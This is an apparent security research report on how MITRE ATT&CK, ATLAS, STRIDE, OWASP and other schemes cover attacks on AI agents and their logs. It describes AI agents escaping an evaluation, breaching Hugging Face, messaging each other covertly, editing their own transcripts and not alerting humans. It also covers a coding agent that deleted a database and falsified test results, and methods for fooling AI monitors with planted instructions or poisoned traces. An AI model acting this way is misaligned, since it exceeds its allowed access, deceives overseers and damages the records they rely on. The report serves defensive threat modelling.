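T1685 would fit this attack too. One of MITRE's examples is Goopy, malware that can turn off Outlook's warnings about macros, the small programs embedded in documents. Macro warnings and approval prompts both make a person decide before something potentially harmful runs, so an analyst could reasonably record both numbers for an agent that has lost its approval prompts.

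### Agent traces

Truncating a trace means stopping it early or leaving out some of its steps. T1685 covers this by analogy. APT5, an espionage group, used the tool CLEANPULSE to stop a program from logging certain events, and the malware BOLDMOVE can disable the logging programs on Fortinet's network devices. An intruder who stops an agent's trace collector is doing the same to a newer kind of log. One of MITRE's analytics for detecting T1685 looks for the removal of "sidecar" sensors, helper programs that run in a container next to the main one. A company that collects its traces with a sidecar could use that analytic almost unchanged.

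MITRE's analytics for Windows, Linux, macOS and cloud services check for tools that somebody has stopped, removed or reconfigured, or for data that no longer arrives. A falsified trace, with an invented step in place of a real one, would pass most of these checks because the tools keep running and the data still arrives.

One way an attacker with write access can falsify a trace is to edit the stored file, as Unit 42 did with ordinary cloud logs. Inferring from how such files are stored, I expect this to be no harder when the trace is an ordinary file on the agent's own machine.

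The attacker can also corrupt the information before it reaches the trace. MITRE added two relevant sub-techniques of AI Agent Tool Poisoning in July 2026. In Runtime Response (AML.T0110.002, Feasible), a malicious tool returns false data or made-up errors to the agent. MITRE's example for Implementation (AML.T0110.001, Realized) is an email tool that sends the requested message but silently adds a blind-copy recipient. The agent's trace would show one email to one recipient, which is wrong even though nobody edited the trace. For Implementation, MITRE also cites the security company Koi's report of a malicious email tool that stole users' messages.

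MITRE describes both sub-techniques as ways to control an agent or steal data, so the entries give no advice about their effect on the evidence. An entry for falsified traces would include advice to collect a second record from outside the agent and compare it with the trace. For example, the email provider's log would show the additional recipient, and a gateway between the agent and its tools could record each call independently. Collecting these records costs money and takes storage, and few teams are likely to do it if neither framework suggests it.

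### Memory and conversation history

ATLAS has an entry for manipulating a user's chat history, but the entry doesn't cover the agent's memory, which can also be evidence. For example, an investigator asking why the retailer's assistant began approving large refunds may find a stored note saying that managers allow them. To explain the behaviour, the investigator also needs to find out who put the note there.

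*A Practical Memory Injection Attack against LLM Agents* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who had no direct access to an agent's memory but got malicious records into it just by sending the agent questions. The agent generated the misleading records itself while answering, stored them as useful experience and retrieved them later when somebody else asked a related question. An investigator would find a record in the agent's own words and could easily take it for an ordinary mistake.

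AI Agent Context Poisoning covers planting such records, although MITRE is concerned with the agent's later behaviour. Under Memory Hardening, MITRE recommends watching for repeated updates that the agent has written itself, which could expose this attack. Investigators would also need the corrupted memory, so operators should save it before restoring a good version.

### Text written for an AI monitor

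Some security teams now use a language model to read logs or agent traces and flag anything suspicious. Logs contain a lot of text chosen by outsiders, such as file names, web addresses and prompts. An attacker can use one of these fields to tell the monitor that the activity is an approved test. The monitor may then fail to flag the activity, even though the log is complete and accurate.

Check Point's research team found malware in 2025 that contained such a message for AI analysis tools, but it failed against the models the team tried. *Adaptive Attacks on Trusted Monitors Subvert AI Control Protocols* (Terekhov, Panfilov and colleagues, 2025) reports more success in an experiment where one model did a task and another checked its work for sabotage. Frontier models doing the task consistently got past a range of monitors by putting known prompt injections in their output. The attacker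 in that experiment knew how the monitoring worked, which an outsider might not.

MITRE cites Check Point's report in the ATLAS entry for Virtualization/Sandbox Evasion, but only as a source for how malware recognises an analysis environment. The entry doesn't mention the message to AI tools, although the report's title is about that message.

The closest description is the sub-technique for indirect prompt injection. A reader who sees the monitor as another model reading untrusted text could fairly count this attack as covered by analogy. Some of ATLAS's advice also applies, particularly its advice to treat outside content as data. But ATLAS also recommends filtering retrieved documents before they reach the model and removing injections from inputs. Applied to a log, these measures could delete the line that proves the attack.

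A separate entry could give defenders better advice for this case. They would keep an untouched copy of the log and run some fixed rules on it alongside the model. They would also treat any instruction addressed to an AI as suspicious, since log fields rarely contain one for innocent reasons. A company that tests its own monitors would have to exclude those tests. The rule is easy to write, but a careful attacker can rephrase the message to avoid it.

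### The link between a request and an action

Someone investigating an agent's behaviour usually needs to know who asked for an action. The retailer's refund system records that the assistant paid eleven refunds, but it can't show whether a customer asked for them, a fraudster's attachment caused them or a scheduled task ran twice. Finding that out requires an identifier that links the original request to each later call. An attacker who removes the identifier, or reuses one from a legitimate request, leaves records that are each correct but can't be linked together.

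ATLAS describes several situations in which the connection is lost without anyone deleting anything. In July 2026, MITRE extended AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0053, Demonstrated) to cover agents that open special links that make another installed program act. The agent never selected that program as a tool, so the action may avoid the usual confirmation. The trace would probably show only that the agent opened a link.

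Shared conversations create a similar problem. MITRE's example is an agent in a Slack channel, where a malicious message from one person can influence how the agent responds to everyone else. If that message leads the agent to delete a file while answering a colleague, a simple log will record the deletion as the colleague's.

In the closest ATLAS technique, AI Agent (AML.T0108), the attacker may hide actions from the user, but the link stays in the logs. T1685 doesn't fit well either, because the attacker doesn't disable a tool or stop a log.

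ATLAS's mitigations could make the problem worse if a team follows them literally. MITRE recommends logging the agent's identity but doesn't mention the user it acts for. When several agents share a tool, MITRE recommends that the tool take on the identity and permissions of the agent calling it. This is sensible for limiting access, but the database behind the tool may then record only the agent. When an agent represents a single user, MITRE recommends delegating access from that user's account, and the database may then be unable to distinguish the agent from the user.

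The evidence that attackers cut this link on purpose is weaker than for the other attacks in the table, since these examples mostly show how easily it breaks by accident. The case for an entry rests on the third condition. Defenders would have to pass a request identifier and the user's identity through every call, and could raise an alert for any action that arrived without them. Developers have to build this in before an incident, because nobody can add the identifiers afterwards.

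### Is a broad entry enough?

The argument against new entries starts with the wording of MITRE's T1685, which includes "disrupting preventative, detection, and response mechanisms across host, network, and cloud environments". That covers nearly every safeguard an AI service has. The recorded examples include attackers who disabled the checking of digital signatures on system files, and a penetration-testing tool that can switch off the sandbox around Java programs. MITRE did not create a separate technique for each.

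The Waterbear malware complicates the verdict of "missing" for falsified traces. It intercepts a security product's queries to the operating system and hides certain processes and network connections from the results. The product keeps running but receives false data, which is very similar to a poisoned tool misleading an agent's trace. T1685 therefore already covers false data as well as missing data. The verdict rests on the lack of usable advice, and someone who only wants to classify the incident could use T1685 without error.

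Duplicates also make more work for security teams, who have to map their detection rules to each new entry and only recently had to renumber many of those rules for v19. Overlapping entries would make incidents harder to count, as already happens with deleted files. More entries also mean more mistakes. For example, the description of Web Session Cookie in ATLAS 2026.07 refers readers to a technique for stealing cookies but gives its number as AML.T0103, which belongs to Deploy AI Agent, instead of AML.T0113.

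In its July 2026 ATLAS text on AI Agent Tool Poisoning, MITRE advises that ordinary malware delivered inside an agent tool may be better classified as a malicious package, because the tool's own function hasn't been subverted. By the same reasoning, an intruder who deletes a trace file from a server has committed ordinary log tampering. Although the file concerns an AI agent, the act, the permissions and the evidence are the same as for any other file.

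The argument for more specific entries is that they would give defenders more to act on. MITRE's cloud analytic for T1685 names AWS CloudTrail, two other Amazon security services and Microsoft's Defender, but no guardrail logs, model-invocation logs or agent traces. It also doesn't identify the permission that lets someone edit a guardrail, or describe normal guardrail activity. An engineer could build every alert the entry recommends and still miss a guardrail whose threshold has dropped to zero.

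A broad entry can also obscure how often a specific attack occurs. If analysts record disabled guardrails under T1685 with the antivirus cases, anyone who later wants to know how often attackers disable AI safeguards will have to read the examples one by one. That makes it harder to gather the evidence that would justify a more specific entry.

T1685 is good enough for naming an incident, but it gives a team building detection rules for an AI service too little to work with. For the attacks covered by analogy, the sensible remedy is for MITRE to add an AI service analytic to T1685's detection strategy and a reference from Modify AI Agent Configuration to T1685, without creating any new technique. The case for separate entries is stronger for the three missing attacks, because defenders would have to collect records they may not currently keep. ATLAS is probably the better place for those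 entries, since it accepts demonstrations as evidence and changes monthly.

### When a gap has already closed

Claims that a framework lacks an entry can be wrong. A draft gap analysis from March 2026 by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, reported that ATLAS had no tactics for lateral movement or for command and control, the stage in which attackers communicate with machines they have compromised. MITRE's July 2026 data file contains both tactics, with Command and Control dated 11 April 2024 and Lateral Movement dated 27 October 2025, both before the draft.

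An old copy of ATLAS probably explains part of the mistake. The draft's counts of 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques match MITRE's figures for version 5.0.0, which predates the Lateral Movement tactic. But an old copy can't explain why Command and Control is also missing. ATLAS now has 16 tactics, or 15 without Lateral Movement, so Command and Control was almost certainly among the 15 in the draft's count.

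The draft's figures for ATT&CK have a similar problem. It gives 216 techniques and 475 sub-techniques for v16, released in October 2024, but MITRE's page for that release lists 203 and 453. The larger figures probably come from a later version. A reader who trusted the version number would compare the wrong releases and might report changes that never happened.

None of this makes the draft's other findings wrong, but it does mean that showing an entry is missing takes more checking than showing that one exists, which a single quotation can do. To show that an entry is missing, a reviewer has to search the whole current release, including entries with unexpected names and entries under other tactics.

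The verdicts in the table also need to be checked against ATT&CK v20, because one of the AI-focused techniques that MITRE announced for it could cover a falsified trace or a misled monitor. A team that plans to write its own entry for any of the three attacks without one should first search the full v20 release for words such as "agent", "prompt" and "guardrail" as well as "log".

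## Do the frameworks fit an AI agent that interferes with its own monitoring?

The frameworks only partly fit such an agent. An entry in ATT&CK or ATLAS can describe what the agent did, which records would show it and how to limit the damage. It helps much less with who the attacker was, how they got in and what they wanted, because MITRE wrote both frameworks about an adversary who attacks somebody else's system. Here, the organisation itself deployed the agent and gave it an account.

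### An actor with valid permissions

Suppose the retailer's assistant can write to the folder that holds its own traces, and it deletes a week of them. It may have been following an instruction that somebody planted, freeing disk space so that a stalled task could finish, or removing the record of a shortcut it had been told not to take. The same account would run the same command in all three cases, but only the first involves an outside attacker.

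Something similar contributed to the best-documented incident of 2026. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking ability and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, traces the behaviour back to May. OpenAI had given its agents a shared credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages, so that they could install what they needed. The agents used it to leave one another messages, without having to exploit a vulnerability. A rule for detecting stolen accounts would not have flagged this. Many workloads used the same credential, so investigators could not tell from a login alone which agent was responsible.

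Later, agents exploited flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet and gain administrator rights, which is an intrusion. The agents were insiders only at OpenAI, and at Hugging Face they acted much like ordinary intruders. They logged in with credentials that users had exposed online, ran commands on its servers and moved on to other systems.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents involved no escape, because a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left internet access on, although the prompt told the models there was none.

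### What the reports say about logs and monitoring

Two of the three reports describe interference with records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the evaluation organisation METR carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, reviewed roughly 1,300 transcripts, meaning agent traces that also include the model's written reasoning. In about 7% of them, agents had altered parts of their own transcripts. All the alterations METR found were small tests and easy to spot. METR found no case of an agent successfully editing a transcript after the fact, but could not rule this out. The review stopped at 13 July, after which agents gained further access to OpenAI's infrastructure.

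OpenAI reports that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs, but that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see.

These accounts are hard to reconcile because METR found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may mean different logs. METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publishing and did not try to confirm its claims, so the conflict remains unresolved. METR's finding is more specific, so I would give it more weight on whether any record changed.

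Anthropic doesn't report any interference with logs or monitoring, but it also doesn't say that it looked for any, so this is weak evidence that none took place. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally uses to prevent misuse, so there was also less monitoring to interfere with. Anthropic says that watching the evaluation logs in real time would have helped expose the problem sooner.

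### Which parts of an entry still work

The answer depends on whose point of view the analyst takes.

| Part of an entry | For the organisation that runs the agent | For an outside victim |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Works | Works |
| Log source | Works if the agent cannot alter the record | Works |
| Mitigation | Works in part, because the agent needs some permissions to do its job | Works |
| Group attribution | No suitable group | No suitable group, though the victim may identify the operator |
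| Initial access | Often none | Works |
| Intent | Hard to establish, even with the agent's reasoning | Very hard to establish from the victim's own logs |

Two behaviour-based alerts went off at OpenAI, and neither depended on whether a person or a model was responsible. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a systematic search for network services that accept connections. Responders traced it to a run of ExploitGym, the hacking test later involved in the intrusion, and the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. On 19 July, an alert about unusual identity-related activity started the investigation that led to Hugging Face.

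The June failure was in the decision that followed the alert. OpenAI doesn't give a reason for the advice, but an approved test is a convenient explanation for strange traffic. An analyst looking for an outside adversary may well close the case after learning that the activity came from inside.

The evidence on log sources supports ATT&CK's advice to keep a copy of the logs out of the intruder's reach. According to METR, agents often edited the log files they could access, but this did not change the transcripts, which a separate mechanism recorded. A separate copy helps less if the trace was false from the start.

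Unlike human intruders, agents also leave written reasoning as evidence. OpenAI estimates in hindsight that the system it now uses to monitor this reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This suggests that an ATT&CK detection strategy for agents should include reasoning as a log source where the operator can record it.

The mitigations have a more mixed record. After agents compromised Artifactory in June, OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the vulnerable paths. Within days, agents found another way to exchange messages through the same software. ATT&CK's advice on restricting accounts depends on defenders being able to withhold permissions from the attacker, but an agent that has to install packages needs some access to wherever they are stored. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from that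 environment.

OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their investigations by finding the same credentials and outside account in both. This allowed only limited attribution. It identified the operator, as it might have identified a criminal's server, but not a group of the kind ATT&CK lists, with members and habits that analysts can follow from one campaign to the next.

### The problem of intent

Intent is even harder to use for separating Stealth from Defense Impairment with an agent than with a person, but we can still ask whether the actor changed a control or a record. Altering a transcript changes a record, so it falls under Defense Impairment. METR also found agents giving malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions, which belongs under Stealth because it left the defences and their records unchanged.

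Intent still matters when deciding what to do next. In the reasoning METR examined from the July case, agents tampered with their transcripts to fool an automated scorer, never to fool people. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents were trying to defeat a safeguard that did not exist. Even if it had existed, it would have been a grading program rather than a security control. But investigators rely on the same transcripts, and altering them damages the evidence just as much, whoever the agents meant to deceive.

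An agent's written reasoning is better evidence of purpose than investigators usually have about a human intruder, but it is far from conclusive. METR had too much text to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the model often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that the model had misled it. METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation into an incident like this, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months.

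Anthropic's three incidents show how little the effects reveal about the reasoning behind them:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered early on that its attack might be real, then talked itself back into the view that everything was simulated. Its malicious software package ran on 15 real systems.
- An internal research model concluded late in its run that the target was real, and stopped.

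The victims' logs would show unauthorised access in every case. Anthropic writes that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing its own goal, and considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't behave as its developers intend. Anthropic benefits from that interpretation, but the open internet connection and the misleading prompt support it. They support it least for Opus 4.7, which had noticed the mistake.

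### Have ATT&CK or ATLAS recorded these incidents?

There is no clear sign that the frameworks have recorded an incident involving a laboratory's own agents. MITRE's release notes for ATT&CK v20, which came out after all three reports, don't mention one. This isn't conclusive, because the summary names only a few of v20's 57 campaigns for company networks and cloud services.

ATLAS 2026.07 is probably too early to include Anthropic's disclosure or the reports by OpenAI and METR. MITRE lists the collection as last modified on 27 May, though the latest changes to individual entries date from 31 July. Anthropic published its disclosure on 30 July, and the other two reports appeared almost four weeks later. A later monthly release could include any of the three.

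Because there is no official record, there is no official list of techniques. T1685 is the nearest match in ATT&CK for the altered transcripts, and the use of exposed credentials at Hugging Face fits Valid Accounts. ATLAS is less helpful than its focus on AI suggests, because its closest entries, Deploy AI Agent and AI Agent (AML.T0108), are both written for cases with an outside attacker. Neither describes an agent that the organisation launched for a legitimate task and that no outsider controlled.

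Lack of evidence is no longer a good reason to leave these incidents out, since few intrusions have produced such detailed public reports. The more likely difficulty is classifying them. OpenAI says that such behaviour does "not always fit neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents covers the Anthropic cases in a partly AI-generated entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which treats them as malfunctions. A malfunction has no adversary, so it has no obvious place in ATT&CK.

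### How far the comparison with human insiders goes

ATT&CK's focus on external adversaries also leaves out an employee who deletes logs with their own password, but its entries on log clearing still describe the act accurately. Analysts can use those entries for an AI agent in the same way, leaving initial access blank.

Security teams commonly distinguish between insiders who mean harm, insiders who make mistakes and insiders whose accounts have been hijacked. An agent that follows a planted instruction resembles the employee with a hijacked account. Anthropic's internal research model resembles an employee who was given wrong information and stopped after finding out. The agents in the Hugging Face attack are closer to employees who knowingly break the rules, since many of the agents noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Fortune (2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee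 who worked on the company's analysis, who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". This is compatible with knowingly breaking the rules, because someone can exceed their authority without wanting to cause damage.

The comparison with a dishonest employee fails because many agents may take part and their peers may not report them. METR found that more than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board before the attack quickly joined in. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none did. Organisations rely partly on colleagues to report a dishonest employee, but they can't assume that one agent will report another, so a second agent is a poor substitute for an independent log.

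The threat of dismissal or prosecution may restrain an employee, but it has no obvious equivalent for an agent. But an organisation can study an agent in ways it could never study a person. After the incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model compromised infrastructure during the same kind of test. The model's tendency to do this could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. OpenAI could also shut down every copy of the research model that drove the attack.

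### Should a framework list an agent as an adversary?

One argument for listing agents is that defenders need the same alerts and speed of response against agents like these as against a human group. OpenAI itself compares the agents' behaviour to coordinated attacks by traditional threat actors, and reports that they went from running code on one Hugging Face worker to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours. Listing agents would also give responders a reason to keep investigating when suspicious activity turns out to come from an approved run. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, already has a category for rogue agents.

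Calling a model an "adversary" implies a settled hostile purpose, which none of the three reports establishes. The label could also draw attention away from the people who chose the permissions and left the connection open. A profile would also be less useful for a model than for a group, because groups keep their habits, while OpenAI's measurements suggest that a model's behaviour can change greatly with the instructions and software around it. A profile of "GPT-5.6 Sol" based on a test with reduced safeguards would be a poor guide to the same model's behaviour in a customer's product. The research model behind most of the activity is no longer running, so its profile would describe an actor that nobody is likely to encounter again.

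On balance, an agent belongs in an organisation's threat model as a possible actor, but not in ATT&CK's list of groups. MITRE could still record the Hugging Face intrusion as a campaign without attributing it to a group, and add the altered transcripts to T1685 as an example. This would document the behaviour for defenders without requiring MITRE to determine the agents' goals.

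## What do other threat-modelling schemes add on AI actions that cannot be traced?

Other schemes mainly add a name for the problem and some advice on protecting records. ATT&CK and ATLAS describe what attackers do, so their entries apply to a missing record only if somebody prevented, altered or deleted it. Several other schemes treat an untraceable action as a fault in the system even if nobody attacked it, so they cover the LLMjacking victims who had never turned logging on. But these schemes rest on few real incidents and give security teams little they could turn directly into an alert.

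### Behaviour, property or component

Threat modelling means working out what could go wrong with a system and what to do about it. ATT&CK starts from attacker behaviour, so a team using it to model the retailer's support assistant would look up how intruders have disabled logs and check whether they could do the same to the assistant's logs.

The team could instead start from a property that should always hold, for example that the retailer can show who asked for each refund, and look for ways it could fail. Or the team could start from a component, such as the software that stores agent traces, and list what could go wrong with it.

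Neither of these approaches depends on reported attacks, which helps with new technology. But both produce long lists of possible failures without showing which ones attackers actually cause. ATT&CK's recorded examples provide that information.

### Repudiation in STRIDE

STRIDE starts from security properties. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg developed it at Microsoft in the 1990s, according to *Taking Maestro in Stride*, a blog post by the security-testing company Bishop Fox. STRIDE stands for six threats: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A team usually draws a diagram of its system and considers the six threats for each part.

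Repudiation means someone can deny an action because no reliable record of it exists. Suppose a customer asks the retailer's assistant why her coat hasn't arrived, and the assistant cancels the order. She says she never asked for that. The order database shows that the assistant's account cancelled the order at 14:02, but not who wanted it cancelled. She may have asked and then changed her mind, the model may have misread her message, or a courier's web page may have contained a hidden instruction.

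Without a record of the request, the customer can deny a request she made, and the retailer can deny a mistake its assistant made. To settle the dispute, an investigator needs her message as the model received it, the tool call, and an identifier that links the two. The retailer is a party to the dispute, so a log that its staff can edit is weak evidence in its favour.

STRIDE's repudiation category covers actions that cannot be traced to a request, a problem that has no adequate entry in ATT&CK or ATLAS. STRIDE also separates this problem from its causes. For example, deleting the customer message that prompted an action is tampering, and repudiation is one of the results. Poor design can also lead to repudiation without any tampering.

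STRIDE does not include recorded incidents or detection analytics, and agents fit awkwardly into its diagrams. Bishop Fox points out that an agent can be a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. A team that draws an agent only as a process could easily forget that it also acts for other people, and that somebody may later have to prove whom it acted for.

### OWASP's lists for AI agents

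OWASP's *Agentic AI* (version 1.1, December 2025) lists 17 threats to AI agents. One of them, Repudiation and Untraceability (T8), covers actions that nobody can trace or account for because of "insufficient logging or transparency in decision-making processes".

T8 combines two problems with different remedies. In OWASP's example of an office assistant, the company has no log of what the agent did and needs to start keeping one. In an example about expense claims, an attacker uses prompt injection to make a "logging agent" remove fraudulent transactions from the log. Here the log exists, but an AI model has permission to edit it. This attack resembles planting text for an AI monitor to read, except that the misled model can also destroy the evidence.

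OWASP recommends comprehensive logging and real-time monitoring, with logs that are cryptographically signed and immutable. A signature is a code that a program calculates from a log entry with a secret key, so the code no longer matches if someone later changes the entry. ATLAS's AI Telemetry Logging mitigation leaves out this protection.

However, a signature doesn't show that an entry is true, because an agent that holds the key can sign an invented step. Signing each entry separately also doesn't reveal deletions, unless the entries are numbered or each contains a code calculated from the one before. The key and the numbering therefore have to be out of the agent's reach.

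Some of OWASP's other advice would help investigators even if nobody tampered with the log. OWASP suggests recording when people override an agent's recommendations, and flagging high-risk decisions that were first refused and later approved. It also recommends taking snapshots of an agent's memory for forensic analysis.

Searching only for T8 misses related threats elsewhere in the list. Tool Misuse (T2) includes an attacker tricking a home-security agent into clearing its intrusion logs. Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks (T11) includes an agent writing setup scripts with hidden commands that disable logging. Identity Spoofing (T9) includes an attacker acting in another user's name so that the other person takes the blame. Even a complete and correctly signed log could then name the wrong person.

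T8's three scenarios give no victims, dates or sources, so they show what could happen but not how often it does. T8 also has no equivalent of ATT&CK's analytics.

OWASP also publishes a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, and released the 2026 edition on 10 December 2025 (OWASP, 2025). None of its ten headings concerns traceability. The closest is Rogue Agents (ASI10), which OWASP summarises as "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Teams can use this category for an agent that misbehaves without an outside attacker. ATT&CK and ATLAS have no equivalent category.

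The two lists use "rogue" differently. In *Agentic AI*, Rogue Agents (T13) are malicious or compromised, and agents that go wrong without malicious input fall under Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors (T7). OWASP also classifies one incident in two ways. A coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a real database and produced false test results that hid the failure. In the Top 10 announcement, OWASP gives this as its example of a rogue agent. In *Agentic AI*, published the same month, it puts the incident under supply chain attacks and partly blames poor separation between test and live systems. Anyone counting incidents by OWASP category should therefore record which list they used.

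Although the Top 10 has no heading for untraceable actions, OWASP includes Agent Untraceability among the ten core risks in version 0.8 of AIVSS, its system for scoring the severity of agent risks.

### MAESTRO's layers

MAESTRO starts from components. The Cloud Security Alliance published it on 6 February 2025 as a blog post by Ken Huang, one of its fellows. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, divides an agent system into seven layers, from the underlying model up to the market in which agents and users meet. Three of the layers contain threats close to the three attacks that lack an adequate entry in ATT&CK and ATLAS:

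- **Evaluation and Observability (layer 5)** includes "Poisoning Observability Data", in which attackers manipulate the data that reaches a monitoring system in order to hide incidents. A falsified agent trace fits this well.
- **Security and Compliance (layer 6)** assumes that some agents work as security tools. It includes attackers who get past such an agent or take control of it, so a misled AI monitor belongs here.
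- **Agent Ecosystem (layer 7)** includes Repudiation, which covers the difficulty of tracing an action back to an agent.

The layers also help a team follow one attack through a system. An intruder who breaks into the container that runs the retailer's assistant (layer 4) could alter the assistant's traces (layer 5). This would mislead the security agent that reads them (layer 6) and leave the retailer unable to explain a refund (layer 7). An analyst using ATT&CK would probably record separate techniques and could miss that they all depended on the same write permission.

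MAESTRO offers much less guidance on what to do. Most threats get a single sentence. Huang advises readers to adopt controls for the threats in each layer "as listed above", but those lists contain only threats. His general measures, such as system-wide monitoring and red teaming, don't include keeping a second record of tool calls outside the agent. The post has no catalogue of incidents either.

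Huang defines repudiation as AI agents "denying actions they performed", which could also mislead. An agent can give a false report of its work, but in most disputes a person or a company will be the one denying the action. A team that took the definition literally might test whether its agent tells the truth and never check whether anyone else could prove what the agent did.

OWASP calls MAESTRO a comprehensive extension to STRIDE, though this opinion isn't independent, since Huang was a core contributor to *Agentic AI*. According to the *MAESTRO* playbook, an online reference for applying the method, MAESTRO complements OWASP's threat list and doesn't replace it. This seems right, because OWASP supplies much of the practical advice that MAESTRO leaves out.

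### Records that prove too much

A complete record can harm the people in it. Huang's layer 5 includes leaks of sensitive information through logs and monitoring dashboards. He also describes LINDDUN, a scheme for privacy threats, which treats non-repudiation as a threat, whereas STRIDE treats it as a property to protect. A retailer wants proof that a customer asked for a refund, but someone who has asked a health assistant about an embarrassing illness may have good reason not to want proof that they asked.

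A company may later have to delete a customer's data, which complicates OWASP's advice to make logs immutable. One compromise is to keep the text of conversations in a separate store with its own deletion date, and put only identifiers, times and tool calls in the permanent log. After the deletion date, the company could still show which request led to which action, but not what the customer had written. ATT&CK's and ATLAS's entries on logging give teams little help with this choice.

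### NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI models

NIST, the US government's standards institute, published the current edition of its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), in March 2025. It sorts attacks mainly by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, corrupting its output or extracting private data. Its index of attacks has no category for logs or audit trails because the taxonomy covers attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and deleting a log file doesn't do that.

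Vassilev and colleagues write that monitoring and logging what users do may help operators notice prompt injection and respond, for example by banning an account. Their short section on agents doesn't mention logging, although a missing record does the most damage when agents are involved.

The taxonomy is more useful on the limits of AI monitors. Vassilev and colleagues warn that models used to detect harmful text can also be attacked, and may fail in the same cases as the model they monitor. They also suggest designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious people will produce malicious output. On that assumption, a system should never rely on a model alone to write its own log.

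One attack in the taxonomy uses a hidden instruction to tell a model that it isn't allowed to use a certain tool, and the model stops using it. Vassilev and colleagues don't discuss logging tools, but if an agent has to call a tool to write to its audit log, the same attack could stop the logging without changing any setting.

Teams should check NIST's attack identifiers before importing them. In June 2025 NIST reported an error on page x, where Vassilev and colleagues begin their index.

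### D3FEND's empty page

D3FEND is MITRE's catalogue of defences, a counterpart to ATT&CK. It links its defences to ATT&CK's techniques through "artifacts", which are digital objects such as files, processes and user accounts. If an attack changes a kind of file and a defence monitors that kind, D3FEND infers that the defence may be relevant. Such links would be valuable for Disable or Modify Cloud Log (T1685.002) because its v19 entry in ATT&CK lists only one mitigation.

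On 25 August 2026, however, MITRE's *Disable or Modify Cloud Log* page in D3FEND had no artifacts, and therefore no inferred defences. It contained ATT&CK's definition and an invitation to contribute. The page already used the number that MITRE introduced in April, so an old copy of ATT&CK doesn't explain the gap. MITRE may have filled in the page since then, so a team should check it again before relying on this.

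Software that imports D3FEND's links would therefore find no defences against the technique, although some exist, such as alerts on changed logging settings.

### The schemes compared

| Scheme and edition | Starts from | What it adds to ATT&CK and ATLAS | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE, 1990s | Properties a system should have | Covers actions that someone can deny, even without an attacker | Incidents, analytics and a clear place for agents |
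| OWASP *Agentic AI*, v1.1, December 2025 | Threats to agents | A named entry for untraceable actions; signed logs and memory snapshots | Documented cases of log tampering; analytics |
| OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, 2026 edition, December 2025 | The most serious risks to agents | A category for agents that misbehave on their own | A heading for traceability |
| MAESTRO, February 2025 | Layers of an agent system | Threats close to all three missing attacks | Controls for each threat; incidents; analytics |
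| NIST AI 100-2 E2025, March 2025 | Attackers' goals against AI models | Warnings about the limits of AI monitors | A category for logs; logging advice for agents |
| D3FEND, page of 25 August 2026 | Defences and the objects they protect | A way to link attacks to defences | Any link for T1685.002 |

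## How is a threat model extended to cover the missing techniques?

A team extends its threat model by listing the safeguards and records in its own AI service, matching each to a framework entry, and writing local entries where nothing fits. The work has eight steps:

1. Write down which release of each framework the team is using.
2. List the service's safeguards and records.
3. For each one, ask who could stop, alter, falsify or delete it.
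4. Look for an existing entry that describes the act.
5. Mark the match as direct, by analogy or absent.
6. Write a local entry for anything absent.
7. Give every item a log source, a mitigation and a test.
8. Set a review date that follows the frameworks' releases.

A team has to build its list of attacks by starting from the service. If it starts from the framework and checks whether each technique applies, it will find only attacks that MITRE has already described.

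### Fixing the releases

"ATT&CK v20" is slightly too vague for the record, because MITRE's October 2026 release notes link to data for both v20.0 and v20.1. Similarly, v19 had reached v19.2 by August. According to MITRE's *Version History*, the second number marks small releases that correct typos and data but don't typically add content. A minor release will therefore rarely change a mapping, but recording the second number takes little effort and helps if an imported file later turns out to contain an error. MITRE also keeps permanent links to old versions, so a later reviewer can open the same text the team read.

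OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can act on its user's computer, has a public threat model based on ATLAS. *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)* gives its own version, 1.0-draft, in the header, but no ATLAS release. If the threat model has no ATLAS number for a threat, a reader can't tell whether ATLAS lacked an entry or MITRE added one afterwards.

### Listing the safeguards and records

OpenClaw's threat model is a better guide to the second step. It lists the components in scope, including the program that runs the agent, the gateway that handles logins and routing, the connections to chat services and the marketplace for add-ons. A team can go through its own components in the same way and note what each one blocks and records. It also helps to ask an investigator which records they would need to explain a wrong refund, because some may not exist yet.

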